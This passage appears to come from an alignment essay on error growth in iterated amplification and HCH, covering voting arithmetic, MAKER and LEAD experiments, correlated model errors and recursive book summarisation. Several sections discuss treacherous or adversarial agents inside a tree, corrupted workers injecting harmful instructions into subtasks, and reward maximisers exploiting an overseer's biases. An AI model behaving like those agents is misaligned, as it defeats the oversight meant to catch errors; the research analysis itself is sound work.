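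Dai also worried that meta-execution could introduce new flaws, because splitting a task into subtasks is much like programming, and programmers make mistakes. In his 2016 proposal, Christiano had already limited his promise to weaknesses that came from people, and he later gave an example of the kind of mistake Dai had in mind. An agent asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which action is best by that description. Both questions look harmless, but the second starts a search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be slightly wrong, and that search may find something the user would have stopped. Christiano agreed that workers can't avoid this just by being sensible. They would have to understand which kinds of search are dangerous, which he regarded as an open theoretical problem.

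### Bad content that spreads without an attacker

HCH might produce harmful questions by itself. A tree of copies that follows every relevant line of thought may reach a question that makes one copy reconsider her goals, and she may then slant her answers to influence the copies above. Defenders of HCH reply that ordinary human thinking has produced few such questions, so a tree that avoids mechanical searches through huge numbers of ideas should rarely reach one. They also suggest keeping messages short and having the copies refuse questions about politics or decision theory.

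Short messages are a weaker protection than they seem. Nobody can fit much of a case for a new world view into 280 characters, but the first message only has to make the parent ask a question whose answer continues the argument. Refusing whole subjects is also a flawed defence, because people may need help with exactly those subjects. It also assumes that no attacker outside the tree can send messages to HCH. Such an attacker wouldn't have to avoid those subjects, and could run a mechanical search for a message that looks harmless but leads some copy deep in the tree to the dangerous question.

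Another view is that the larger danger comes from *attractors* rather than from rare, carefully designed inputs. An attractor is content that tends to make its readers produce more of the same. For example, very sad messages might lead people to write very sad replies. If an attractor is slightly altered, the next reader's response moves back towards the usual pattern. A pattern of flashing lights that made viewers copy it would be a poor attractor, because one small copying mistake would probably break the effect. Strong attractors are likely to resemble ordinary human tendencies taken to an extreme.

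Making bad inputs harder to find offers little protection against attractors, because copies can run into one without anyone searching for it. As the copies drift away from the question, their answers may just get worse, without the copies turning against anyone. HCH seems especially exposed because every copy has the same temperament, so a message that appeals to one will appeal to all.

Attractors are probably easier to remove than rare adversarial inputs, because they depend on features of the whole system that a designer can change, for instance by putting a group of different people at each position. People thinking alone also fall into ruts, and research has still made progress, but a researcher returning to a problem the next day remembers far more than a copy in HCH can learn from a short message. Christiano worried about a related process, in which a large group favours whatever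 ideas spread best until some of those ideas pursue ends of their own. He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to groups would probably solve this, but that nobody yet had the tools to analyse it.

### How far corruption travels between agents

Saunders argued that high-bandwidth oversight becomes more dangerous as a tree grows. With more workers, it is more likely that at least one becomes corrupted, and if workers can exchange long messages, that one may corrupt many others, whereas an ordinary random error produces one wrong answer.

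How many others a corrupted worker can reach depends on her position and on the order of work. In the citation tree, a leaf worker's note can reach only the three people above her. A corrupted worker in charge of a part can put harmful instructions into the tasks she hands to 10 batch workers and, through them, reach 100 leaf workers.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, false claims also spread much further from a central agent than from a worker. An instruction could spread more or less easily than a claim, because an agent may repeat a claim without acting on it, or may recognise an order as out of place.

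In the form of amplification that Christiano and colleagues proposed, the expert asks subquestions one at a time, so a harmful answer to the first can also shape every later subquestion. The expert could prevent this by sending out all the subquestions before reading any answers, but then she couldn't use one answer to choose a better next question.

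## Can repeating subtasks and voting remove errors?

If the editor sends out her questions before reading any answers, she can also send the same question to several workers and compare their replies. Replies are easy to compare when they can be checked for an exact match, as with a yes or no, a number, or a move in a game. Open-ended answers are harder to vote on, because someone has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing.

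### A majority of three

Suppose three workers check the same citation, and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if all three are wrong, which has probability ε³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε). Adding these gives

3ε² − 2ε³

Taking the majority answer of three independent workers cuts a 1% error rate to 0.03% and a 10% error rate to 2.8%. The relative gain shrinks as workers get worse. When each worker is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 35% of the time. When each is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than a single worker.

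Yes-or-no questions are the hardest case for voting, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Brun, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, studied projects that send calculations to volunteers' computers, some of them faulty or malicious. They compared asking whether 2² equals 4 with asking what 2² is. Faulty machines all answer "no" to the first question but may give different numbers for the second, so 4 can win even if most machines are wrong. Similarly, the editor could ask which page of the source supports the sentence. Workers who make honest mistakes would then tend to name different pages, although dishonest workers could still agree on one in advance.

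### When the vote counter also makes mistakes

Von Neumann considered in 1952 what happens if the parts that take the vote are unreliable too. Let a be the chance that each of three inputs is wrong, and let η be the chance that the voting element reports the opposite of the true majority. The output is then wrong with probability

(1 − η)(3a² − 2a³) + η(1 − 3a² + 2a³)

The first term is the probability that the majority is wrong and the element outputs it unchanged, and the second is the probability that the majority is right and the element reverses it. If η is 1/6 or more, the output is less reliable than the inputs for every a below one half. For example, when η is 1/6, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 18.5% of the time.

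The limit of 1/6 comes from inputs that are barely more likely to be right than wrong. If each input is right with probability ½ + δ, where δ is small, an error-free majority vote of three raises the advantage from δ to about 1.5δ. If the voting element errs with probability η, the advantage becomes about 1.5(1 − 2η)δ, which is greater than δ only when η is below 1/6.

Von Neumann's own method alternated levels of computation with levels of voting, and it needed η below 0.0073. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller later proved that the exact limit is 1/6 for formulas built from noisy three-input gates, as Evans and Schulman (2003) recount in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. A formula here is a circuit in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate, as in a decomposition tree. Evans and Schulman found the limits for larger odd numbers of inputs,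 such as 7/30 (about 23%) for five inputs.

An ordinary program can count exactly matching answers with practically no errors, so the editor needn't worry about this limit if she uses one. It matters if a language model compares the answers or reports the result. If that model misreports the winner 2% of the time, the result will be wrong at least 2% of the time, however many workers vote. Voting on the leaves also doesn't repair a bad merge above them, so merges need their own votes.

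### Why a large tree needs only a few more votes

If each of n subtasks has error rate ε, the chance of any error is at most nε, by the *union bound* given earlier. An editor who wants at most a 1% chance of a wrong answer among the n subtasks can therefore aim for an error rate of 1%/n on each. In general, each subtask's error rate has to be well below 1/n.

Voting takes fewer repetitions than it may seem, because the error rate of a majority falls exponentially as the number of votes grows. The table shows how many votes each subtask needs if workers are independently wrong 10% of the time and the editor accepts a 1% chance that any result is wrong.

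| Subtasks that must all be right | Error allowed on each | Votes on each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 31 |

The number of votes needed on each subtask grows with the logarithm of the number of subtasks, so going from a thousand subtasks to a million takes only 12 more votes on each. More accurate workers need fewer votes. If leaf workers misjudge 1% of citations, and each of the 1,000 citations gets five independent checks and a majority vote, the chance that even one final verdict is wrong is just below 1%.

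The editor must be careful about where she repeats the work. Suppose five workers answer each of the 1,111 questions in her tree, and the five who merge a batch all use the same voted subanswers. They produce 5,555 answers. If each worker who merges a batch instead delegates its subquestions separately, the repetition multiplies at each level, and workers check every citation 625 times.

Some questions don't need the logarithmic factor. *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?* (Ben-David, Göös and colleagues, 2020) describes this for algorithms that combine many unreliable yes-or-no answers. For an OR of n answers, the total number of checks needed to be right with a fixed probability, such as two-thirds, grows only in proportion to n. An editor looking for one bad citation can check each a few times, drop those that look fine, and recheck only the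 suspicious ones. Few good citations will keep looking bad, so the list shrinks quickly. But if she wants to know whether the number of bad citations is odd, a mistake on any citation changes the answer. The paper proves that the logarithmic factor is sometimes unavoidable for that question, and also when the parent takes a majority of n different subanswers.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

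A fixed number of votes is wasteful when the early votes agree. Brun and colleagues proposed asking for more votes only until one answer leads by a chosen margin k. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally plausible beforehand, and each vote is right with probability p. If the vote stands at b + k to b, this split is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely if the leading answer is right as if the other one is. The value of b cancels out, so a lead of 106 to 100 is as good evidence as 6 to 0. The leading answer is therefore right with probability

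1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Voting until one answer leads by k votes takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, where p is the chance that each vote is right. With workers who are right 70% of the time, a lead of four gives the right answer about 97% of the time and takes just over nine votes on average. A simple majority needs 19 votes for the same reliability, or 14.2 on average if voting stops as soon as ten agree. However, the editor may have to wait through several rounds of voting on a difficult question.

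### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never be placed on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading language models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, then failed almost completely as more were added.

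The researchers' system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent, a fresh call to a language model. The agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the resulting position, and both go to the next agent. For each step, the system collects answers from agents until one answer leads by k votes. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.

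MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or breaks the required format, then asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about once in a thousand. In one long reply, the model wrongly treated a disk underneath another as movable. It then listed three legal moves where the strategy should allow only one, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Replies that broke the length or format rules were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the researchers allowed long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

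According to the formula, raising the required lead by one vote can greatly improve the odds of solving the puzzle. If each vote is right 99% of the time, a lead of two would almost certainly fail, with about 107 wrong moves expected. A lead of three leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, and the whole puzzle comes out right about 34% of the time. A lead of four raises this to 99% and adds only about one vote per step.

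For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small and cheap OpenAI model. They estimated from a sample of steps that a lead of three would give at least a 95% chance of success. By the formula, this requires each vote to be wrong less than about 0.37% of the time. The model completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Most steps needed only three or four votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong replies the researchers printed, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto the disk it had misidentified as the top one. Two of these replies made the same wrong move but recorded the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different answers. Exact matching probably helped the right answer, because it split the wrong votes. When the researchers drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead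 kept growing.

### Why voting favours small steps

The lead that MAKER needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows roughly as s × ln s. Larger subtasks are much more expensive. If each agent makes m moves in one reply, the expected cost is about

c × s × k/(pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

where c is the cost of generating one move. The factor pᵐ⁻¹ appears because two replies agree only if all m moves match, and long replies rarely do. With p at 99% and the same k, asking for 100 moves at a time multiplies the cost by 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

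Small pieces are useful for voting because their answers repeat often enough to be counted. Decomposition can therefore help even if the model is no more accurate on the pieces, whereas the earlier argument required them to be easier enough to offset the errors from combining them. MAKER also discards invalid replies, so if a share v of replies is valid, it needs 1/v times as many. This is worthwhile when the remaining votes are sufficiently more accurate or less correlated.

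### What the Hanoi run leaves untested

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, so the agents only had to carry it out, and each step had exactly one right answer. They also fixed the decomposition in advance at one move per agent, so the run didn't test whether a model can split a problem correctly. They state these limits, describe the run as a test of execution rather than insight, and acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle.

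A smaller experiment in the same paper did test decomposition. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, and other agents voted on the proposals. Agents also voted on the solutions and the merges. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six digits. This experiment is closer to the editor's tree, but there are well-known ways to split a multiplication, so it doesn't show that voters could recognise a good way to split a question like "what could go wrong with this plan?"

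### Steps that most copies get wrong

MAKER's formula uses the same p for every step, and one exception can ruin the result. Suppose votes are right 99.9% of the time on all steps except one in a million, where they are right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes all agree. The system gets that step right 23% of the time if it requires a lead of three votes, and 1.7% of the time if it requires a lead of ten. If most copies of a model give the same wrong answer to a question, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Brun and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that failures depend on the machine and never on the task. They noted that no amount of redundancy helps if all machines fail on the same task.

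In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row and have to swap sides by sliding or jumping. With n checkers of each colour, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. The researchers again supplied the strategy and gave each step to a separate call. In the Towers of Hanoi, errors were rare at every step they tested, which supports Meyerson's explanation of why voting worked there. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few.

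The proposed remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for several independent answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves it has already accepted, then votes on the current step until one answer leads by three votes. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

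| Model | Checkers of each colour | One answer per step | Voting to a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but never solved it with 15. A constant error rate per step can't explain this, because the puzzle with 16 takes more moves. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the puzzle with 15 right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. Some context therefore let the model correct an error that copies working on that step alone kept making. But with Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 14 checkers of each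 colour, LEAD did worse than voting, succeeding in 84% of runs while voting succeeded in all of them.

Unanimous answers could also be wrong. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's copies agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of initial answers from 17 to 70, so that at least one would be more likely to differ. LEAD also uses a lot of tokens. With o4-mini and 13 checkers of each colour, it used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

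The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAKER because the voting method tested did not discard suspicious replies. Pushkin and Abbé doubted that discarding would catch systematic errors. But the main error they describe is leaving out a checker or adding one to a long row of the same colour, which a program could detect by counting. In the Hanoi run, MAKER's format check similarly rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A comparable check might have removed many of the wrong votes in Checkers Jumping. However, such a check requires a rule that every valid answer must satisfy, and there is no such rule for a question like whether a source supports a sentence.

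### How often different models make the same mistake

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different steps, and suggested combining them, but did not test this. The evidence is less encouraging on questions of knowledge and judgment. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study found that models chose the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer both failed on about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those questions. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An editor who used these models as her first two voters would learn almost nothing from their agreement.

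Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms. Each firm chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate, but it shows that consulting another model helps little when the models agree so much.

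The three models' forecast errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had a mean correlation of 0.77. If the models' errors are typically the same size, averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error by roughly 8%, compared with 42% for three independent forecasts. The correlation was about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave an answer that differed from the reference on 172 items, or 5.7%. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to get about half the items wrong to produce that rate. Some reference answers may be mistaken, and some items are harder than others, but a vote among the four would still differ from the reference on all 172.

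Two models can make the same mistake because they are similar or because the question is hard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these causes. It takes five answers from each model to every question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compares each answer from one model with each answer from another. It counts how often both are wrong in the same way, then compares that count with what the two models' error rates and the other models' choices on that question would predict. This helps identify models that are unusually similar. But the total rate of shared errors is a better guide to whether voting will work, because a tempting wrong option misleads even models that are otherwise unrelated.

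### Finding a good answer and recognising it

Voting uses an answer's popularity as evidence that it is right. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analyse systems that use other evidence too. The paper distinguishes *coverage*, the chance that at least one proposal is good, from *identifiability*, the ability to tell a good proposal from a bad one. In the earlier example of searching for a source, asking more researchers improves coverage but doesn't make the checker any better.

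The proof of this point uses a task with M possible actions, one of which secretly spoils the result. A model picks among them at random. If M is 1,000, then 99.9% of its proposals are good, but no number of samples reveals which action is bad. To choose reliably, the system needs outside information, such as a test that the bad action fails.

The main theorem bounds the chance of failure at one step. A model makes h proposals, each good with probability at least α. Critics check each proposal v times. They never reject a good one, and each check rejects a bad one with probability at least β. The system then compares the surviving proposals in pairs, with r votes on each pair, and picks the one that wins the most comparisons. In each vote, a good proposal beats a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ. If all these attempts are independent, the step fails with probability at most

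(1 − α)ʰ + h²(1 − β)ᵛ × e^(−2rσ²)

The first term is the chance that none of the proposed steps is good, and the second bounds the chance of choosing a bad step when a good one is available. For a task that takes at most L steps, the union bound multiplies the whole expression by L. Any positive σ is enough in principle, because more votes can make the second term arbitrarily small. But if the model has no chance of proposing a good step in a share B of cases, the first term can't fall below B. Neither extra judging nor more samples from the same model can help with those cases.

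The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks scored by hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. With eight attempts, at least one passed on 79.0% of tasks, and the researchers' system chose a passing one on 76.4%, which is 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight attempts passed, so better selection would not have helped. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The model seems consistently unable to solve some tasks, although hidden tests that wrongly reject good programs would produce the same result.

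On a set of harder mathematics problems, selection by a judge raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, against a ceiling of 75.0%, and did much better than a majority vote. A judge may pick a right answer even when it is not the most common one, which a majority vote cannot do. But in one of the researchers' tests, a badly chosen judge gave a worse result than a single attempt.

These experiments mostly tested the choice of a finished answer, so they support the distinction between coverage and identifiability better than they support the bound for long chains of steps. The assumption of independent votes is also doubtful when one model judges the same pair repeatedly. With Qwen3.6-27B writing the programs, the judge's average edge σ was only 0.04. At that edge, the formula requires about 2,700 votes per pair to guarantee a selection error below 1% when choosing among eight proposals without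 critics. Even that guarantee would fail if the judge preferred the worse program on some pairs, because more votes would then make the wrong choice more likely. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, going from one vote per pair to three raised the success rate from 75.5% to 76.2%, and further judging added little.

Giving the judge better information helped more. When the judge of Qwen's programs could see the surrounding code, its edge rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%, even though it chose from the same programs.

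## Do errors grow over repeated rounds of amplification and training?

Voting corrects answers within a single tree. Iterated amplification then trains a model on those answers and uses it to answer the subtasks of the next tree, so an error that survives the voting can carry over to later trees.

### How an error becomes a training target

Suppose the editor trains a citation checker by iterated amplification. In the first round, a bad instruction lets newspaper summaries count as sources, so the tree wrongly accepts 20 citations in 1,000. Those 20 verdicts enter the training data as correct answers, and the new model learns to accept newspaper summaries. In the second round, every leaf worker is a copy of that model, so the mistake no longer depends on anyone's instructions. The editor can't trace its origin because training has discarded the tree.

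Training tends to preserve errors that follow a pattern, but random errors are less likely to survive. If workers randomly skip a line on 2% of citations, most similar citations still have the right verdict, so a model that learns to give the most likely verdict may be more accurate than its training data. Training also adds new errors where the model fails to learn the task.

### Three agents and a vote

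Christiano warned in October 2016 that combining agents makes the result less reliable. In his example, with figures given by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, an agent misbehaves in 1% of its decisions and a larger system combines ten such decisions. If one bad decision is enough to make the system fail, it fails 9.6% of the time. Further rounds of combining soon make failure almost certain, as in the tree of 1,000 citations.

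He proposed *reliability amplification* as a fix. He modeled an agent as a random draw that is benign with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The goal is to build a similarly capable agent that is an adversary much less often.

In his scheme, three agents drawn in this way discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. The vote is lost if two or more agents are adversaries, but the chance of that is only about 3ε².

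A single adversary is much more common, with a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would select the adversary's a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The scheme therefore helps only if benign agents recognise good proposals better than chance. If they let a lone adversary win only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure would turn even a small advantage into a large reduction in failures.

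### Why open-ended answers need a consensus

Ordinary majority voting relies on a single right answer that every working copy of an agent will give. Christiano pointed out that an open-ended task may have many good answers. Suppose 99 answers are good and one is bad, and each agent picks among the 100 at random. Three agents will usually propose three different answers. If those with good answers can't agree on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Christiano's agents therefore have to negotiate a consensus, which takes judgment as well as counting. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' 2026 proof about picking a safe action uses much the same example.

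Negotiation assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. If one in a million of the agents drawn is a malicious superintelligence and the rest are friendly people, two people who deliberate with it will probably end up with a bad outcome, because it will have far more influence on the discussion. Even if it can't win approval for its own proposal, it can sway the choice between the other two proposals. Benign agents of equal ability can counteract this by choosing the better proposal, but they can't counteract a failure too subtle for them to foresee.

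Sequences of actions are harder still. Suppose three workers each devise a plan for finding invented sources in the editor's report, and each proposes a first step that makes sense only as part of that plan. After they vote for one of the steps, only the worker who proposed it knows the rest of the plan, so nobody can take over if that worker fails. Christiano therefore wanted the workers to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He would also have accepted plans shared by pairs of workers, with the third arbitrating if one of the pair failed.

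Deliberation leaves workers less time for the task. If three workers have 15 minutes each and spend ten of them arguing about one another's proposals, each has only five minutes to think about the question. Running a calculation three times on a computer triples the computation required but leaves each copy as capable as before, whereas deliberation also makes each agent somewhat less capable.

### When a round repairs more than it breaks

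In the ideal case, answers match exactly, errors are independent and votes are counted correctly. Suppose each round starts with a majority vote of three on every subanswer and then combines ten voted subanswers that must all be right. Christiano's code for the scheme also put the vote before the delegation. Voting cuts a model's 1% error rate to 0.03%, and combining ten answers raises it tenfold, to 0.3%. The table shows the error rate over five rounds if training copies the results perfectly.

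| Error rate at the start | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 4% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 23% | 77% |

If the error rate starts below about 3.5%, each round removes more error than it adds, and the gains accelerate. At higher rates, the same procedure makes the model useless within a few rounds. It also matters which step comes first. If developers combine ten answers before taking any vote, a 1% error rate rises to 9.6%, and a majority vote among three combined answers lowers it only to 2.6%. Further rounds in this order keep raising the error rate.

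Training is never perfect, and Christiano noted that the reliability of the person and of the learning method limits how far errors can fall. By the same arithmetic, if training makes a further 0.5% of answers wrong in every round, the error rate can't fall below about 0.6%, and the break-even point drops to about 2.8%. If training adds more than about 0.85% per round, errors grow even when the starting error rate is zero.

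A vote of three works well at low error rates because it roughly squares the error rate. If the rate is small enough, one vote can undo the damage from any fixed number of combining steps. Christiano expected deliberation to do worse and merely divide the failure rate by some constant, since benign agents will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal. For that case he gave the condition

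Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

Capability amplification, the delegation step, adds Δ′ to the agent's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′. Reliability amplification, the repair step, subtracts Δ from its capability and divides the failure rate by R. Each delegation therefore needs log R′/log R repairs to return the failure rate to its earlier level. If delegation multiplies failures by 10 and a repair divides them by 5, that is log 10/log 5, or about 1.4 repairs. If each repair removes half as much capability as a delegation adds, the agent still keeps about 30% of the added capability each round. If each repair removes 80% as much, the agent gets weaker every round.

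Christiano thought some method would quite plausibly meet the condition, but called this "definitely not a sure thing". The condition also needs a scale on which one can add and subtract capability, which is easier to find for Go than for advice on economic policy. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objected more generally that no known concrete setup gave all the scheme's variables workable values at once. Answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse. For example, longer deliberation can increase R but will probably increase Δ as well.

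### Questions on which the agent usually fails

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that the scheme assumes a small probability of failure on every question. If the agent usually fails on some questions, voting makes failure on them more likely. Christiano's definition excludes such agents, because it requires a benign agent to be benign on every input. He left the problem of agents that fail on particular inputs to security amplification.

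This split is reasonable, but it doesn't make reliability amplification any safer to use alone. Security amplification would first have to remove every question on which the agent usually fails, or at least make such questions too hard to find. The commenter also found it unclear where the remaining failures would come from if the agent is safe on every input.

Errors could come from luck, either when a model picks its words or when developers train it. A vote among copies of a model can't correct for bad luck in training. If one training run in 100 produces a treacherous model, then ε is 1%. All copies of a model come from the same run, so three voting copies are either all sound or all treacherous, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Developers would have to train several models to make the voters' failures separate, and even those models could share a flaw if they learned from the same amplified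 answers.

Some errors could also grow without any single bad vote. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed errors that are "amplified by amplification" among the obstacles that might defeat his whole approach. Langlois replied that iterated amplification might bring modest gains in capability with a small loss of alignment, and that the loss would increase with the gains. He thought amplification would easily turn into a search over actions and their outcomes, which goes wrong if the person misjudges some outcomes. A vote among three people would not catch this error if they all misjudged the same outcome, because they would all approve it.

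Christiano thought that reinforcement learning might tolerate an overseer's rare failures better than imitation does. If an overseer makes a terrible choice on a random 1% of occasions, a model that imitates her perfectly will make one 1% of the time too. Suppose she instead rates the model's actions from 0 to 1, and gives the wrong extreme on a random 1% of occasions. A terrible action then gets an average rating of 0.01 and a good one 0.99, so a model that maximises its average rating should never choose the terrible action.

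This holds only if training finds the best action almost exactly, as Christiano acknowledged. It also requires that her mistakes be random. If she always overrates one kind of bad action, a model that maximises its rating will choose that kind every time.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop of amplification and training on five toy tasks in 2018. Depending on the task, the model X had to apply a shuffling rule many times, work out a variable's value from a chain of up to 64 definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label of a point's group. A hard-coded algorithm H decomposed the questions and merged the subanswers.

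Four processes ran in parallel. The first recorded the subquestions and final answers H gave while answering questions with X's help. The second trained another model, H′, to imitate H's decisions. The third had H′ and X answer many more questions together, and the fourth trained X to predict those answers. H′ was included to spare a future human expert most of the work.

X learned all five tasks without training on a list of correct answers. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. H supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

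The experiments suggest that training can succeed despite bad subanswers from a model that is still learning. X began by answering at random, so most of its subanswers were useless. But H could answer the simplest questions without X, by looking up facts. X learned those answers, which let H and X answer slightly harder questions, and X then learned from those in turn. Wrong targets also didn't last long, because the system trained on each answer about ten times, then discarded it and computed new ones with a better X.

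The lookups were always correct. To apply a shuffling rule eight times, for instance, H asked X to apply it four times and then four more, and a single application was a lookup. A set of answers that is consistent at every level of this task therefore has to be the true one. The rules of a game provide a similar independent check, because they determine who has won regardless of the program's predictions. One commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested removing this check from a program like AlphaZero to see whether its training became unstable. The editor has no such lookup for whether a source supports a sentence, so her model could settle on answers that are consistent but wrong.

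Some accuracy was lost at every level, even in this favourable setting. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it learned from. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers from X. In the shuffling task, the hardest questions are five levels deep, and each split needs two correct answers from the level below. If training adds a 0.1% error rate at each level and nothing corrects the errors, the total at the top is about 3.1%, because the inherited errors double each time. X therefore had to learn each level very accurately for the losses to stay slight.

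Some of H's decompositions included steps that could correct errors in X's answers. In the network task, H asked X for the next point on the shortest route, got a second candidate either from X or at random, and checked whether each was one step away. If only one passed, H kept it, and if both did, H asked for their distances and kept the closer one. H answered "?" when subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues also computed subanswers with an average of X's recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable.

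The overseer, H, made no mistakes in these experiments and read every fact correctly. The experiments show that the loop can correct the errors a model makes early in training, but they give little evidence about what happens when a person splits a question badly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments also leave open whether people can decompose real tasks at all.

### Summaries of summaries

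In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to summarising novels, a task with no exact answers, using versions of GPT-3 that they trained at OpenAI. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then merged these summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and the results in batches of two to eight, usually ending with a single summary three levels above the passages. The model learned from human-written summaries and from people's choices between pairs of its own summaries.

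The human evaluators judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries, so any mistake in them counted as fact. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. One level up, a summary that repeated the proposal would count as accurate, while one that correctly described a dance would seem wrong. Training would therefore reward the model for repeating its own mistake.

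Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original book, which they thought might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They decided against it because the models could read only 2,048 tokens at once and the change would have complicated the work.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries by people. Whole-book summaries were also rated significantly lower than summaries from any of the subtasks. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated as summaries were combined. The change of standard probably contributed too, since the people who rated whole-book summaries had read the books and could see mistakes that the subtask ratings had to ignore. An editor who checks each merge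 only against its own subanswers would overestimate the quality of the final answer for the same reason.

Some of the loss came from omissions. If a growing resentment between two characters appears only in small details, each too minor for its chapter's summary, the final summary will miss it. Wu and colleagues also had a separate model answer questions about the stories using the summaries. On a measure of overlap with the reference answers, the model scored 21.0 with the summaries from one level below the top and 18.5 with the final summary, which is shorter and so had to leave something out.

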